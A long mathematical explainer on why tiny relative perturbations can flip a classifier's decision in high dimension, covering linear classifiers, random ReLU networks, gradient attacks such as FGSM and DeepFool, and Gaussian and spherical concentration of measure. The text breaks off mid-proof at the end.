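# Why a vanishing relative perturbation can flip a classifier's sign in high dimension

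## Scores, norms and what counts as a small perturbation

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly so that a classifier's decision about it changes. The best-known cases are photographs. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows a picture of a panda that a neural network recognises correctly, and a copy with almost imperceptible added noise that the same network labels a wombat. Researchers have known of the effect in deep networks since 2013, and it occurs in accurate classifiers as well as poor ones.

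In a space of many dimensions, a change can be tiny compared with the input and still be long enough to move the input into the other class. This part of the explanation isn't specific to vision. Two mathematical arguments make it precise. The first shows that a nearby point of the other class exists. It relies on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost all probability lies close to any set of non-negligible probability. The second uses the gradients of random functions to show why a single step reaches such a point. Both arguments depend heavily on what "small" and "nearby" mean.

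### The score function and its gradient

Write an input as a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d). The dimension d is 784 for a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels, 3,072 for a colour image of 32 × 32 (three values per pixel) and 150,528 for a colour image of 224 × 224. A two-class classifier computes a single real number f(x), the score, and decides by its sign: one class if f(x) is positive, the other if it is negative. The inputs with f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. (With more than two classes, the difference between two classes' scores plays the part of f.)

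The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of the d partial derivatives of f. It points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. For a short enough change δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ,

so the cheapest way to lower a positive score is to move straight against the gradient. A move along plus or minus ∇f(x) is a gradient step. If f were exactly linear, the distance from x to the decision boundary would be |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, the first-order distance.

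Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation δ. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, ‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. If d = 150,528 and every coordinate changes by 0.01, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.01 but the ℓ2 norm is about 3.9. Putting the whole 3.9 into one coordinate instead leaves the ℓ2 norm the same but makes the ℓ∞ norm 388 times as large. In general, the ℓ2 norm lies between the ℓ∞ norm and √d times the ℓ∞ norm. Translating a result from one norm to the other can therefore introduce a factor of √d, which is usually as large as the effect being studied.

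Experiments often use the ℓ∞ norm and theory mostly uses ℓ2, as Montanari and Wu (2022) note in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* when discussing their own choice of norm. One advantage of ℓ2 is that rotating the coordinate axes does not change it. Below, ‖·‖ means the ℓ2 norm.

### Small compared with the input

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) gives the definition that the theory uses. A vector δ is an adversarial perturbation at x if ‖δ‖ ≪ ‖x‖ and f(x) and f(x + δ) have different signs; x + δ is then the adversarial example. The definition requires the relative perturbation, ‖δ‖/‖x‖, to be small and does not refer to human perception.

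Theorists usually fix the input's length at ‖x‖ = √d. The squares of the coordinates then average 1, so a typical coordinate is of order one whatever the dimension d. This choice also keeps the values inside a random network of order one. If a neuron's weights w are independent, each with mean zero and variance 1/d, then its weighted sum w·x has variance ‖x‖²/d = 1.

For some networks, the choice of input scale is only a convention. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, commutes with multiplication by a positive constant. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, can therefore state their bound for any non-zero input, whatever its length. For other activations, the scale matters. Montanari and Wu give the example of a neuron that outputs the amount by which its weighted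 sum exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. If x is much shorter than √d, the weighted sums are all far below 1, so every such neuron outputs zero and a small perturbation does not change the output.

With ‖x‖ = √d, the score of a random two-layer network is typically of order one and so is the length of its gradient, as Bubeck and colleagues show. The first-order distance is then of order one too. That is where the perturbation of length 1 comes from, and its relative size is 1/√d:

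| Input | d | ‖x‖ = √d | Relative size of a perturbation of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, 28 × 28 | 784 | 28 | 3.6% |
| Colour, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 55 | 1.8% |
| Colour, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 0.26% |

The perturbation has the same length in all three rows, but the input gets longer. In a theorem, a "vanishing" relative perturbation is one that tends to zero across a sequence of problems with increasing dimension d. The term doesn't apply to a single network, because its d is fixed.

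Constants can make a bound large at a particular d even if it vanishes as d grows. Bartlett and colleagues bound the relative perturbation by c·√(log(1/p)/d), where p is the probability that the result fails and c grows exponentially with the number of layers. If c·√log(1/p) were 10, the bound would still be small, at 2.6%, for d = 150,528, but for d = 784 it would be 36%, which is too large to call imperceptible. The phrase "with high probability" is also asymptotic in Montanari and Wu, where it means with a probability that tends to one as d grows.

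*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the perturbation by its mean square error per coordinate, ‖δ‖²/d. A perturbation of length 1 has mean square error 1/d, which shrinks as d grows. But if a theorem holds the mean square error fixed, ‖δ‖ grows like √d, and the relative perturbation does not vanish under the normalisation above.

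### Existence, noise and the gradient

Discussions of adversarial examples tend to run together three claims that differ a good deal in strength:

- A point of the other sign exists within a short distance of x.
- Random noise of that length reaches such a point.
- A gradient step of that length reaches such a point.

A classifier can withstand heavy random noise at a point very close to its decision boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the length of the shortest change that flips a decision with the length needed in a randomly chosen direction. For linear classifiers, and for others whose decision boundary is flat enough, the random change must be about √d times as long, where d is the input dimension. If the shortest flip has length 1 and the input has length √d, the noise must be about as long as the input to flip the decision.

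They also studied a case between random noise and the worst case, the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. Its length must be about √(d/m) times that of the shortest perturbation overall. When m is 1% of d, this factor is only 10, so an attacker limited to a small random fraction of the directions is still quite dangerous. The gap between noise and the worst case also exists for norms other than ℓ2. For a randomly oriented linear classifier, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found a factor of order √d for a family of norms that includes ℓ∞.

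A proof that a nearby adversarial example exists may not show how to find it, and the search could in principle be hopeless. Montanari and Wu make this complaint about the concentration argument, which explains how common adversarial examples are but not how easily simple methods find them. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that nearby adversarial examples exist for random networks that apply the same small filter all over an image, but gave no algorithm for finding them. Half a year later, Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that one gradient step finds such an example at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d. That distance is essentially optimal, since a random linear classifier already requires it. Their proof needed stronger assumptions about the architecture,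 including a smooth activation and layers that do not widen too much.

### What is random

Each of these theorems involves a probability, so it matters what is random. In one family of results, the classifier is fixed and the input is random, for instance uniform on a sphere. If both signs take up a non-negligible share of the sphere, most inputs lie near the decision boundary. This holds for any such classifier, trained or not, but it describes random points on a sphere, which do not resemble photographs.

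In the other family, the input x is fixed and can be anything, such as a photograph, while the classifier is random, typically a network with randomly drawn weights. These results show that most such networks have an adversarial example near x. If such a result fails with probability at most p for each x, then for any collection of inputs chosen independently of the weights, a random network has adversarial examples near at least a fraction 1 − p of them on average. This averaging argument doesn't apply to a trained network, because training makes the weights depend on the data.

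### Three definitions of an adversarial example

So far, an adversarial example has meant an altered input that changes the classifier's decision. The literature also uses two other definitions, which *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes. Let h(x) be the classifier's decision, c(x) the true label and x′ the altered input.

- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x).
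- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′).
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x).

All three definitions agree if the classifier labels x correctly and the perturbation doesn't change the true label. Both conditions nearly always hold for accurate image classifiers and tiny perturbations, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat the definitions as almost equivalent in practice.

They can disagree badly elsewhere. In one example from Diochnos and colleagues, each input is 100 random bits, and the true label is "yes" exactly when 20 particular bits are all 1. The learning algorithm starts from the rule "yes if all 100 bits are 1" and drops a bit from the rule whenever it sees a "yes" example in which that bit is 0. Only about one input in a million is a "yes", so a training set of 7,232 examples almost always contains none, and the algorithm keeps its starting rule. That rule misses almost every "yes" input,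 but its error rate is only about one in a million because "yes" inputs are so rare.

A typical input has about half its bits equal to 1. Changing the classifier's decision requires setting every remaining 0 to 1, which takes around 50 changes. The classifier then outputs "yes", which is correct. This counts as an adversarial example under prediction change and corrupted instance, but not under error region. Setting to 1 only the ten or so zeros among the 20 bits that matter changes the true label to "yes", but the classifier still outputs "no". It is now wrong without having changed its decision, which counts as an adversarial example only under error region. The same classifier therefore withstands about 50 changes under the first two definitions and about 10 under error region.

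Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees a mistake. But true labels for the altered inputs are usually unavailable, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out. A network with random weights has no task, so there are no true labels at all. Prediction change is the only one of the three definitions that makes sense for such a network, and "adversarial example" has that meaning from here on.

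### The discovery in 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the phenomenon to deep learning in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation routine, to look for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The search succeeded for every sample on every network they studied, including AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, and small networks for MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 handwritten digits. Their AlexNet illustrations show assorted pictures, all of which the network classifies as "ostrich" after the change.

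On MNIST they reported the root-mean-square change per pixel. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, an average change of 0.058 was enough to bring accuracy down to zero. In 784 dimensions that is a Euclidean length of 28 × 0.058, or about 1.6. (It is not a relative perturbation of 5.8%. Most of an MNIST image is black, so the image is much shorter than √d and the relative perturbation is correspondingly larger.)

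Random noise had far less effect than adversarial changes. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the size of the adversarial changes shown beside it, left the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. The adversarial changes also carried over between networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the training data, made adversarial examples for one, enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel and tested the other network on the resulting images. It misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% for Gaussian noise of the same size.

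*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability that are nevertheless everywhere, much as rational numbers are found near every real number. This would explain why random sampling misses them, but it fits poorly with one of the paper's own results. An average change of 0.062 was enough to fool a linear MNIST classifier with no hidden layers, almost the same as for the deeper network. A linear classifier with two classes has no pockets, because each class fills one whole side of a flat boundary. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed adversarial examples to linearity itself.

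## The linear classifier and the angle between input and gradient

For a linear classifier, the length of the shortest perturbation that flips the sign has an exact formula, which depends on the angle between the input and the gradient. Leaving out any constant term for now, the classifier is f(x) = w·x, where w is a list of d weights. The gradient of f is w at every point, so the first-order distance |f(x)|/‖w‖ is the true distance to the decision boundary.

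The proof is short. To bring the score to zero, a change δ must satisfy w·δ = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, so δ must have length at least |f(x)|/‖w‖. Only a δ parallel to w attains this minimum, namely

δ = −f(x)·w/‖w‖².

This change moves the input exactly onto the boundary, and any longer step in the same direction crosses it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turns the formula into an attack on nonlinear networks. The attack uses ∇f(x) in place of w, takes the step, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats until the sign changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the input crosses the boundary.

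### Random weights

If the d weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d, the score of any fixed input x of length √d is a sum of independent normal variables. The score is therefore normal, with mean zero and variance ‖x‖²/d = 1, whatever the dimension. Its absolute value is below 0.67 in half of all draws and below 1.96 in 95% of them.

The length of w hardly varies. ‖w‖² is a sum of d terms that average 1/d each, so its mean is 1, and its standard deviation is √(2/d), or 0.0036 for d = 150,528. The shortest perturbation that flips the sign therefore has almost exactly the length |f(x)|, with a median of about 0.67. The input has length 388, so the median relative perturbation is 0.17%, and in 95% of draws it is below about 0.5%.

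### The cosine identity

Dividing the length of the shortest flip by the length of the input gives

‖δ‖/‖x‖ = |w·x|/(‖w‖‖x‖) = |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between x and w. So the relative perturbation of a linear classifier is the absolute cosine of that angle. This is true of any w and any x, random or not, and in any dimension. Geometrically, the decision boundary is the flat surface through the origin at right angles to w. An input that is nearly at right angles to w nearly lies in the boundary. In the median case above, the angle is 89.9 degrees.

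Two random directions in high dimension are usually close to perpendicular. Rotating the axes doesn't change the angle between x and w, so we can assume x points along the first axis. The cosine of the angle is then the first coordinate u₁ of the unit vector u = w/‖w‖. The squares u₁², …, u_d² add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. A typical cosine therefore has size 1/√d, which is 0.71 in the plane and 0.0026 for d = 150,528.

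The exact probability density of the cosine t is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), a formula that *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) uses to study many random points at once. For large d, this density is very close to a normal curve with standard deviation 1/√d. At d = 150,528, the chance that |t| exceeds 0.01 is about one in ten thousand.

With a constant term b, the distance to the boundary becomes |w·x + b|/‖w‖, and the cosine identity no longer holds exactly. If b is of order one, the perturbation needed to flip the sign is still of order one. A much larger b would move the boundary far away, but the classifier would then give nearly every input of this length the same label.

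### ReLU networks without biases

A ReLU network isn't linear, but if its neurons have no constant terms (biases), then f(αx) = αf(x) for every positive number α. Differentiating with respect to α, and then setting α = 1, gives

∇f(x)·x = f(x).

The first-order distance divided by ‖x‖ is then |∇f(x)·x|/(‖∇f(x)‖‖x‖), which is again the absolute cosine of an angle, here between the input x and the gradient at x.

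For the cosine to be small, the gradient's direction must have little to do with x, but the gradient depends on which neurons are active at x, and that depends on both x and the weights. Bartlett and colleagues use the symmetry of the random weights to show that the gradient has the same distribution as if a fair coin had decided, independently of the weights, whether each neuron is active. With Gaussian weights, the gradient's direction is then uniform on the sphere, so the cosine has the same distribution as for the linear classifier, at any depth. The median first-order distance at d = 150,528 is therefore again 0.17% of ‖x‖.

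The identity doesn't hold for other activations, but the angle is similar. Montanari and Wu split the gradient of a random two-layer network into a part along x, with length of order 1/√d, and a part perpendicular to x, with length of order one.

The first-order distance approximates the true distance well only if the gradient barely changes on the way to the boundary. This property, called local linearity, must be proved separately and can fail. Bartlett and colleagues show that a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a power of d computes an essentially constant function. Such a network has no adversarial examples, even though the cosine identity still holds for it.

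### Why random noise is so much weaker

If the input moves along a random unit vector v instead of along w, the score changes at the rate w·v, which is typically about 1/√d in size. Flipping the sign then takes a step of length |f(x)|/|w·v|, forwards or backwards along v. Since |f(x)| and √d·|w·v| behave like the absolute values of independent standard normal variables, each is equally likely to be the larger. Their ratio therefore has median 1, and the median step is √d, the length of the input itself. Random noise of length 0.67, the median length of the adversarial change, would typically move the score by less than 0.002.

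*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already related robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations for linear classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues proved the √d gap between the two with explicit constants. For two classes and a single random direction, the distance needed to flip the sign is between 0.31√d and 33√d times the shortest such distance in any direction, with probability at least 90%. The range is wide because a random direction sometimes runs almost parallel to the boundary. If the perturbation can instead be chosen from a random m-dimensional subspace, the range narrows quickly as m grows. From m = 250 upwards, the shortest distance within the subspace is within about 15% of √(d/m) times the shortest distance overall.

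For a curved boundary, the theorem needs a limit on the curvature. Let r be the distance from x to the boundary. At each boundary point, fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side, and let R be the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, counting both sides. The condition is

r/R ≤ (0.2/ζ)·(m/d),

where ζ is a constant that is close to 1 for large m but large for m = 1.

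The factor m/d arises because a random step must travel about s = r√(d/m) to reach the hyperplane tangent to the boundary at its nearest point. Over that distance, a boundary of radius R bends away from the hyperplane by about s²/(2R), which is small compared with r only if r/R is small compared with 2m/d.

This condition is demanding. For d = 150,528 and a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, R must be about 550 times r. For a single random direction at the same confidence level, R must be about 800 million times r, which nobody could check on a real network. Fawzi and colleagues instead looked at two-dimensional slices of the boundaries of trained networks and found them nearly flat, except where the boundaries of several classes meet. They also measured the distance to the boundary in random subspaces for four trained image classifiers of the time. It averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times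 the predicted distance for subspaces down to 1% of the dimensions, so the formula seems to hold well beyond the conditions under which they could prove it.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues made the linear argument in the ℓ∞ norm, starting from the limited precision of digital images. A file with 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier's output shouldn't change if every pixel changes by less than that.

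Suppose each coordinate may change by at most ε. The most damaging change to a linear score moves every coordinate by the full ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight (or the opposite sign, to lower the score). All the products wᵢδᵢ then have the same sign, and the score moves by

ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

If the weights have average absolute value a, the shift in the output equals εad. It therefore grows in proportion to the dimension d, even though no coordinate of the input changes by more than ε.

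With the random weights used above, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.80√d, or 310 for d = 150,528. A change of 0.0022 per coordinate is enough to flip the median input, whose coordinates are of order one. With random signs, a change of ε per coordinate would shift the score by only about ε, instead of 310ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general rule that the distance to a linear boundary in the ℓp norm is |w·x + b|/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Setting q = 2 gives the Euclidean distance, and q = 1 gives the ℓ∞ distance.

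For a nonlinear network, Goodfellow and colleagues replace w with the gradient of the training cost J, which measures how badly the network does on the correct label. Their fast gradient sign method changes the input to x + ε·sign(∇J) and needs only one gradient computation.

Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so for two classes the fast gradient sign method finds the worst possible change within a given limit per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Using the method to change each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. A nonlinear network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images after a change of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that neural networks are too linear to resist it.

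That evidence is weaker than it looks. A change of 0.25 per pixel has a Euclidean length of 7 on a 28 × 28 image, while Szegedy and colleagues needed only about 1.6 for one of their MNIST networks. We can't infer much about how linear the network is near the original image from the success of such a large step.

Zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any weight vector, so training on noisy images does little to protect a network against changes in the harmful direction. In the same experiments, a network trained with random changes of plus or minus ε per pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked images, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples.

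*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the linear explanation on ReLU networks, which are linear on each of a great many small regions. It computed exactly which regions lie on the line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many of them, and directions from the fast gradient sign method tended to cross more than random directions did. The network is therefore not exactly linear between the two images, but it could still be approximately linear, because a line can cross hundreds of regions while the gradient changes only slightly in total. The linear explanation holds only if that total change is small compared with the gradient's length, which a count of regions does not measure.

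### When the signal grows as well

Adversarial changes were relatively smaller on larger images. With the *DeepFool* attack, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found average relative perturbations of 11% and 20% for two MNIST networks, 2.3% and 3.0% for two networks on 32 × 32 colour images, and 0.19% and 0.27% for two networks on large photographs. The medians for a random linear classifier at those sizes are 2.4%, 1.2% and 0.17%. The random model shows the same trend, but the MNIST figures are several times its median, and the three datasets differ in much more than dimension.

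Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, varied only the dimension. They enlarged the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, added a little noise to both versions and trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) on each. The error rate was 2.7% in both cases. Making the classifier mislabel 99% of the digits took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The enlarged images also have about seven times the Euclidean length, so the relative perturbation barely changed, although the dimension rose more than fiftyfold.

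They argue that Goodfellow and colleagues considered only how the perturbation's effect grows in proportion to d. The score w·x also grows in proportion to d if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, so the ratio of the two stays constant.

The objection is right about the enlarged digits but wrong about random weights, because the two cases differ in the signs of the products wᵢxᵢ. If most of the signs agree, the sum of the products grows like d, as does the effect of the perturbation, so their ratio doesn't change with dimension. If the signs are effectively random, the products largely cancel and their sum grows only like √d, while the effect of the perturbation still grows like d. The weights and the pixels can each have the same distribution in both cases, so the proviso about distributions doesn't determine which case applies.

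The relative perturbation needed to flip the sign of a linear classifier without a constant term vanishes exactly when the cosine between x and w tends to zero. Independent random directions meet this condition because their cosine is of order 1/√d. Enlarging a digit replaces each pixel and its weight with about fifty near-copies, which leaves the cosine unchanged. If w points along x, the cosine is 1 and the smallest perturbation that flips the sign must cancel the whole input.

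Tanay and Griffin also built a case in which high dimension does no harm. The images have 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM learns to give no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel on the right. An image reaches the boundary when its right half turns grey, a change of length 35. A typical image has length 41 when measured from the midpoint between the two classes, which removes the constant term. The cosine of the angle between this centred image and the gradient is 0.87, compared with a typical 0.01 for random directions in 10,000 dimensions, and it would be the same at any resolution.

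### How a trained boundary tilts

A trained weight vector is neither random nor perfectly aligned with the data. For this case, Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, derived a version of the cosine formula that covers a whole training set. Let i and j be the average images of two equally large classes. The average distance from the training images to the boundary, counting misclassified images as negative, is

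½‖j − i‖·cos θ,

where θ is now the angle between w and the line joining the two averages. The distance is greatest when w points along that line, as it does in a classifier that simply picks the nearer average. It tends to zero as θ approaches 90 degrees.

A classifier can have a large θ and still be accurate. Suppose the images hardly vary along some direction z. Adding a multiple of z to w hardly changes any score on real images, but tilts the boundary closer to them. In Tanay and Griffin's worked example, the data follow a normal distribution whose variance along z is a millionth of the variance in the other relevant direction. Tilting w from 9 to 81 degrees towards z changes the classification of only 0.2% of the inputs. If w starts in the plane containing z and the line between the averages, this tilt reduces the average distance to the boundary by a factor of about six.

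A high-dimensional space has many such directions, but a classifier does not have to use them. The weights of the linear SVM trained on the digits looked much like the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. The changes that made it misclassify digits were plainly visible, unlike the noise-like patterns that make deep networks misclassify photographs.

According to Tanay and Griffin, overfitting pushes a linear classifier to tilt. They trained SVMs on pairs of MNIST digits while varying the strength of L2 regularisation, a penalty on the length of w. With a strong penalty, w lined up with the difference between the class averages, and the boundary stayed far from the data. With a weak penalty, w turned towards directions of low variance to fit a few hard-to-fit training images, and the average distance from the data to the boundary became very small. The lowest error on new digits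 came at an intermediate penalty, so the most accurate classifier was not the one with its boundary farthest from the data.

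## Concentration of measure: why most points lie near a decision boundary

The exact distance formula for a linear classifier applies only to a flat decision boundary. Concentration of measure applies to a boundary of any shape, as long as each class takes up a non-negligible share of the space. However, it shows only that most inputs drawn at random from a suitable distribution lie near the boundary.

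For a flat boundary, the earlier argument still works with the weights and the input exchanging roles. If w is a fixed vector of length 1 and the d coordinates of x are independent standard normal numbers, the score w·x is also standard normal, and half of all inputs lie within 0.67 of the boundary. Émile Borel observed something similar for a cube in 1914, as Ledoux recounts in *The concentration of measure phenomenon*. If each coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1, almost the whole cube lies within ε√d of the central hyperplane perpendicular to (1, …, 1), for any fixed ε > 0 and large enough d. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the distance to that hyperplane is √d times the absolute value of the coordinates' average.

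Among all boundaries that divide the space in the same proportions, a flat one lies farthest from Gaussian inputs.

### Neighbourhoods and the concentration function

Let A be a set of inputs, such as one class, and let μ(A) be its probability. The ε-neighbourhood of A, written A_ε, contains every point within distance ε of some point of A. If A is a class, A_ε consists of the class and all the inputs that a perturbation of length at most ε can move into it.

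The concentration function, in the form used by Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, is

h(α, ε) = the smallest possible μ(A_ε) among all sets A with μ(A) ≥ α.

The function h(α, ε) takes the worst case over shapes, and α is usually ½. For a uniform point on the interval from 0 to 1, h(½, 0.1) is only 0.6, because the 0.1-neighbourhood of the left half reaches only to 0.6. In a concentrated space, h(½, ε) is close to 1 even when ε is far smaller than the typical distance between two points. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, describes the phenomenon in this form, with α = ½, for spaces built from many independent parts.

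### Lévy's inequality on the sphere

To compute h, we need to know which set has the smallest neighbourhood. On a sphere, Paul Lévy's isoperimetric inequality shows that, among all sets with a given share of the surface, this is a spherical cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. For a share of one half, the cap is a hemisphere.

It remains to measure the neighbourhood of a hemisphere. Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, proved a clean bound for the unit sphere in more than two dimensions. If μ(A) ≥ ½, then

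μ(A_t) ≥ 1 − ½e^(−dt²/2),

with the distance t measured along the surface. On a sphere of radius √d, the same neighbourhood has width s = t√d and the bound becomes 1 − ½e^(−s²/2). The dimension has cancelled. Any set covering half of this sphere has 99% of the sphere within a distance of 2.8, whether the radius is 28 or 388.

Klartag (2026), in *Isoperimetry and Convex Geometry in High Dimensions*, presents an argument of Gromov and Milman that shows why the shape of A matters so little. It is simplest for a solid ball, which behaves much like the sphere because most of its volume lies just under the surface. Let S be any half of the unit ball by volume, and let T be everything in the ball at distance ε or more from S. If x is in S and y is in T, their midpoint satisfies

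‖(x + y)/2‖² = (‖x‖² + ‖y‖²)/2 − ‖x − y‖²/4 ≤ 1 − ε²/4.

All the midpoints therefore lie in a slightly smaller ball. In high dimension, this ball has far less volume, at most a fraction e^(−dε²/8) of the original. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the volume of the set of midpoints is at least the geometric mean of the volumes of S and T. Since S fills half the original ball, T fills at most a fraction 2e^(−dε²/4) of it. The constants are worse than Lévy's, but the argument uses only the volume of S.

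### The Gaussian inequality

For inputs with independent standard normal coordinates, the corresponding result has an exact form. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Then for every set A,

μ(A_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(A)) + ε).

Christer Borell and, independently, Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson proved this in the 1970s, according to Latała's survey *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*. Aubrun's *Gaussian concentration* (2020) derives it from Lévy's inequality. The first d coordinates of a uniform random point on a sphere of radius √N in N dimensions approach independent standard normal variables as N grows. In the same limit, the caps of the sphere become half-spaces, the sets of points on one side of a hyperplane.

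The inequality is an equality for half-spaces. Let A be the set where w·x ≤ a, with ‖w‖ = 1. Its ε-neighbourhood is the set where w·x ≤ a + ε. Since w·x is a standard normal number, A has probability Φ(a) and its ε-neighbourhood has probability Φ(a + ε). *Isoperimetric and stable sets for log-concave perturbations of Gaussian measures* (2014) records that half-spaces are the only sets that attain equality, up to sets of probability zero.

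Other shapes grow faster than a half-space. A half-space with half the probability grows to 84% when we add every point within distance 1 of it. A ball around the origin with half the probability has a radius of about √d. The length of a Gaussian vector has a standard deviation of only about 0.71, so adding 1 to the ball's radius raises its probability to about 92%.

The same check shows why the bound doesn't depend on d. Whether a point lies in a half-space depends only on w·x, whose distribution is the same in every dimension. Each added coordinate leaves that distribution unchanged but adds about 1 to ‖x‖², so the distance to the other class stays the same while the input's norm grows.

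### A class with 1% of the space

Suppose a classifier assigns 1% of Gaussian space to one class. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.326, the points within 2.326 of that class make up at least half of the space. Increasing the distance by another 2.326 raises this share to at least 99%, so at least 99% of all inputs lie within about 4.65 of the small class. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) use the same two stages, expanding a small set to half the space and then to nearly all of it. Their argument applies to any concentrated space, even if nobody knows which shape's neighbourhood grows most slowly there.

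The table shows the distance for classes of other sizes, and that distance as a percentage of ‖x‖ = √d.

| Share of the class | Distance that covers 99% of inputs | d = 784 | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.33 | 8.3% | 4.2% | 0.60% |
| 10% | 3.61 | 13% | 6.5% | 0.93% |
| 1% | 4.65 | 17% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| One in a million | 7.08 | 25% | 13% | 1.8% |
| 10^(−100) | 23.6 | 84% | 43% | 6.1% |

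At d = 784, reaching even the 1% class can require a change of 17%, which is not small. But these are bounds for the worst-shaped class, and the actual distance may be much shorter. For example, if the 1% class consists of two opposite half-spaces, each containing 0.5% of inputs, then 99% of inputs lie within 2.56 of it.

The Gaussian distribution can also describe noise around a single image. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate and a linear classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies. The nearest error is then 0.23 from the original image in any dimension. A typical noisy copy is 0.17 away in three dimensions, but 5.54 away in 3,072 dimensions.

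For a curved boundary, the guarantee covers the noisy copies but not the original image. At least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the error region, but the original can be much farther from one. Suppose the classifier errs exactly on the points more than about 5.7 from the original. In 3,072 dimensions, 1% of the noisy copies also fall in this region. A theorem about most points in a Gaussian distribution can fail at the centre, because the centre is a very untypical point.

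### The same result for score functions

Concentration also applies to functions. Suppose the gradient of the score function f has length at most L everywhere, so a step of length t changes the score by at most Lt. Then the share of inputs whose score differs from the median score M by more than Lt is at most 2Φ(−t). In any dimension, at least 99% of the scores therefore lie within 2.6L of the median.

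This follows from the inequality for sets. The inputs with f(x) ≤ M make up at least half of the space, so at least a share Φ(t) of all inputs lies within t of one of them. The score at those nearby inputs is at most M + Lt. Applying the same argument to the inputs with f(x) ≥ M bounds the scores from below. Conversely, the statement for functions implies the one for sets, because the distance from x to a set A is a function whose gradient has length at most 1. Aubrun and colleagues explain this equivalence for the sphere.

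The lecture notes *Concentration of Gaussian measure* (Tel Aviv University, 2005) contain a direct proof of a weaker version, which shows the connection with gradients. Two independent Gaussian inputs x and y are typically √(2d) apart, or 549 for d = 150,528. A function with L = 1 could in principle differ by that much between them. To see why it does not, travel from x to y along the arc

u(α) = x cos α + y sin α, with α running from 0 to π/2.

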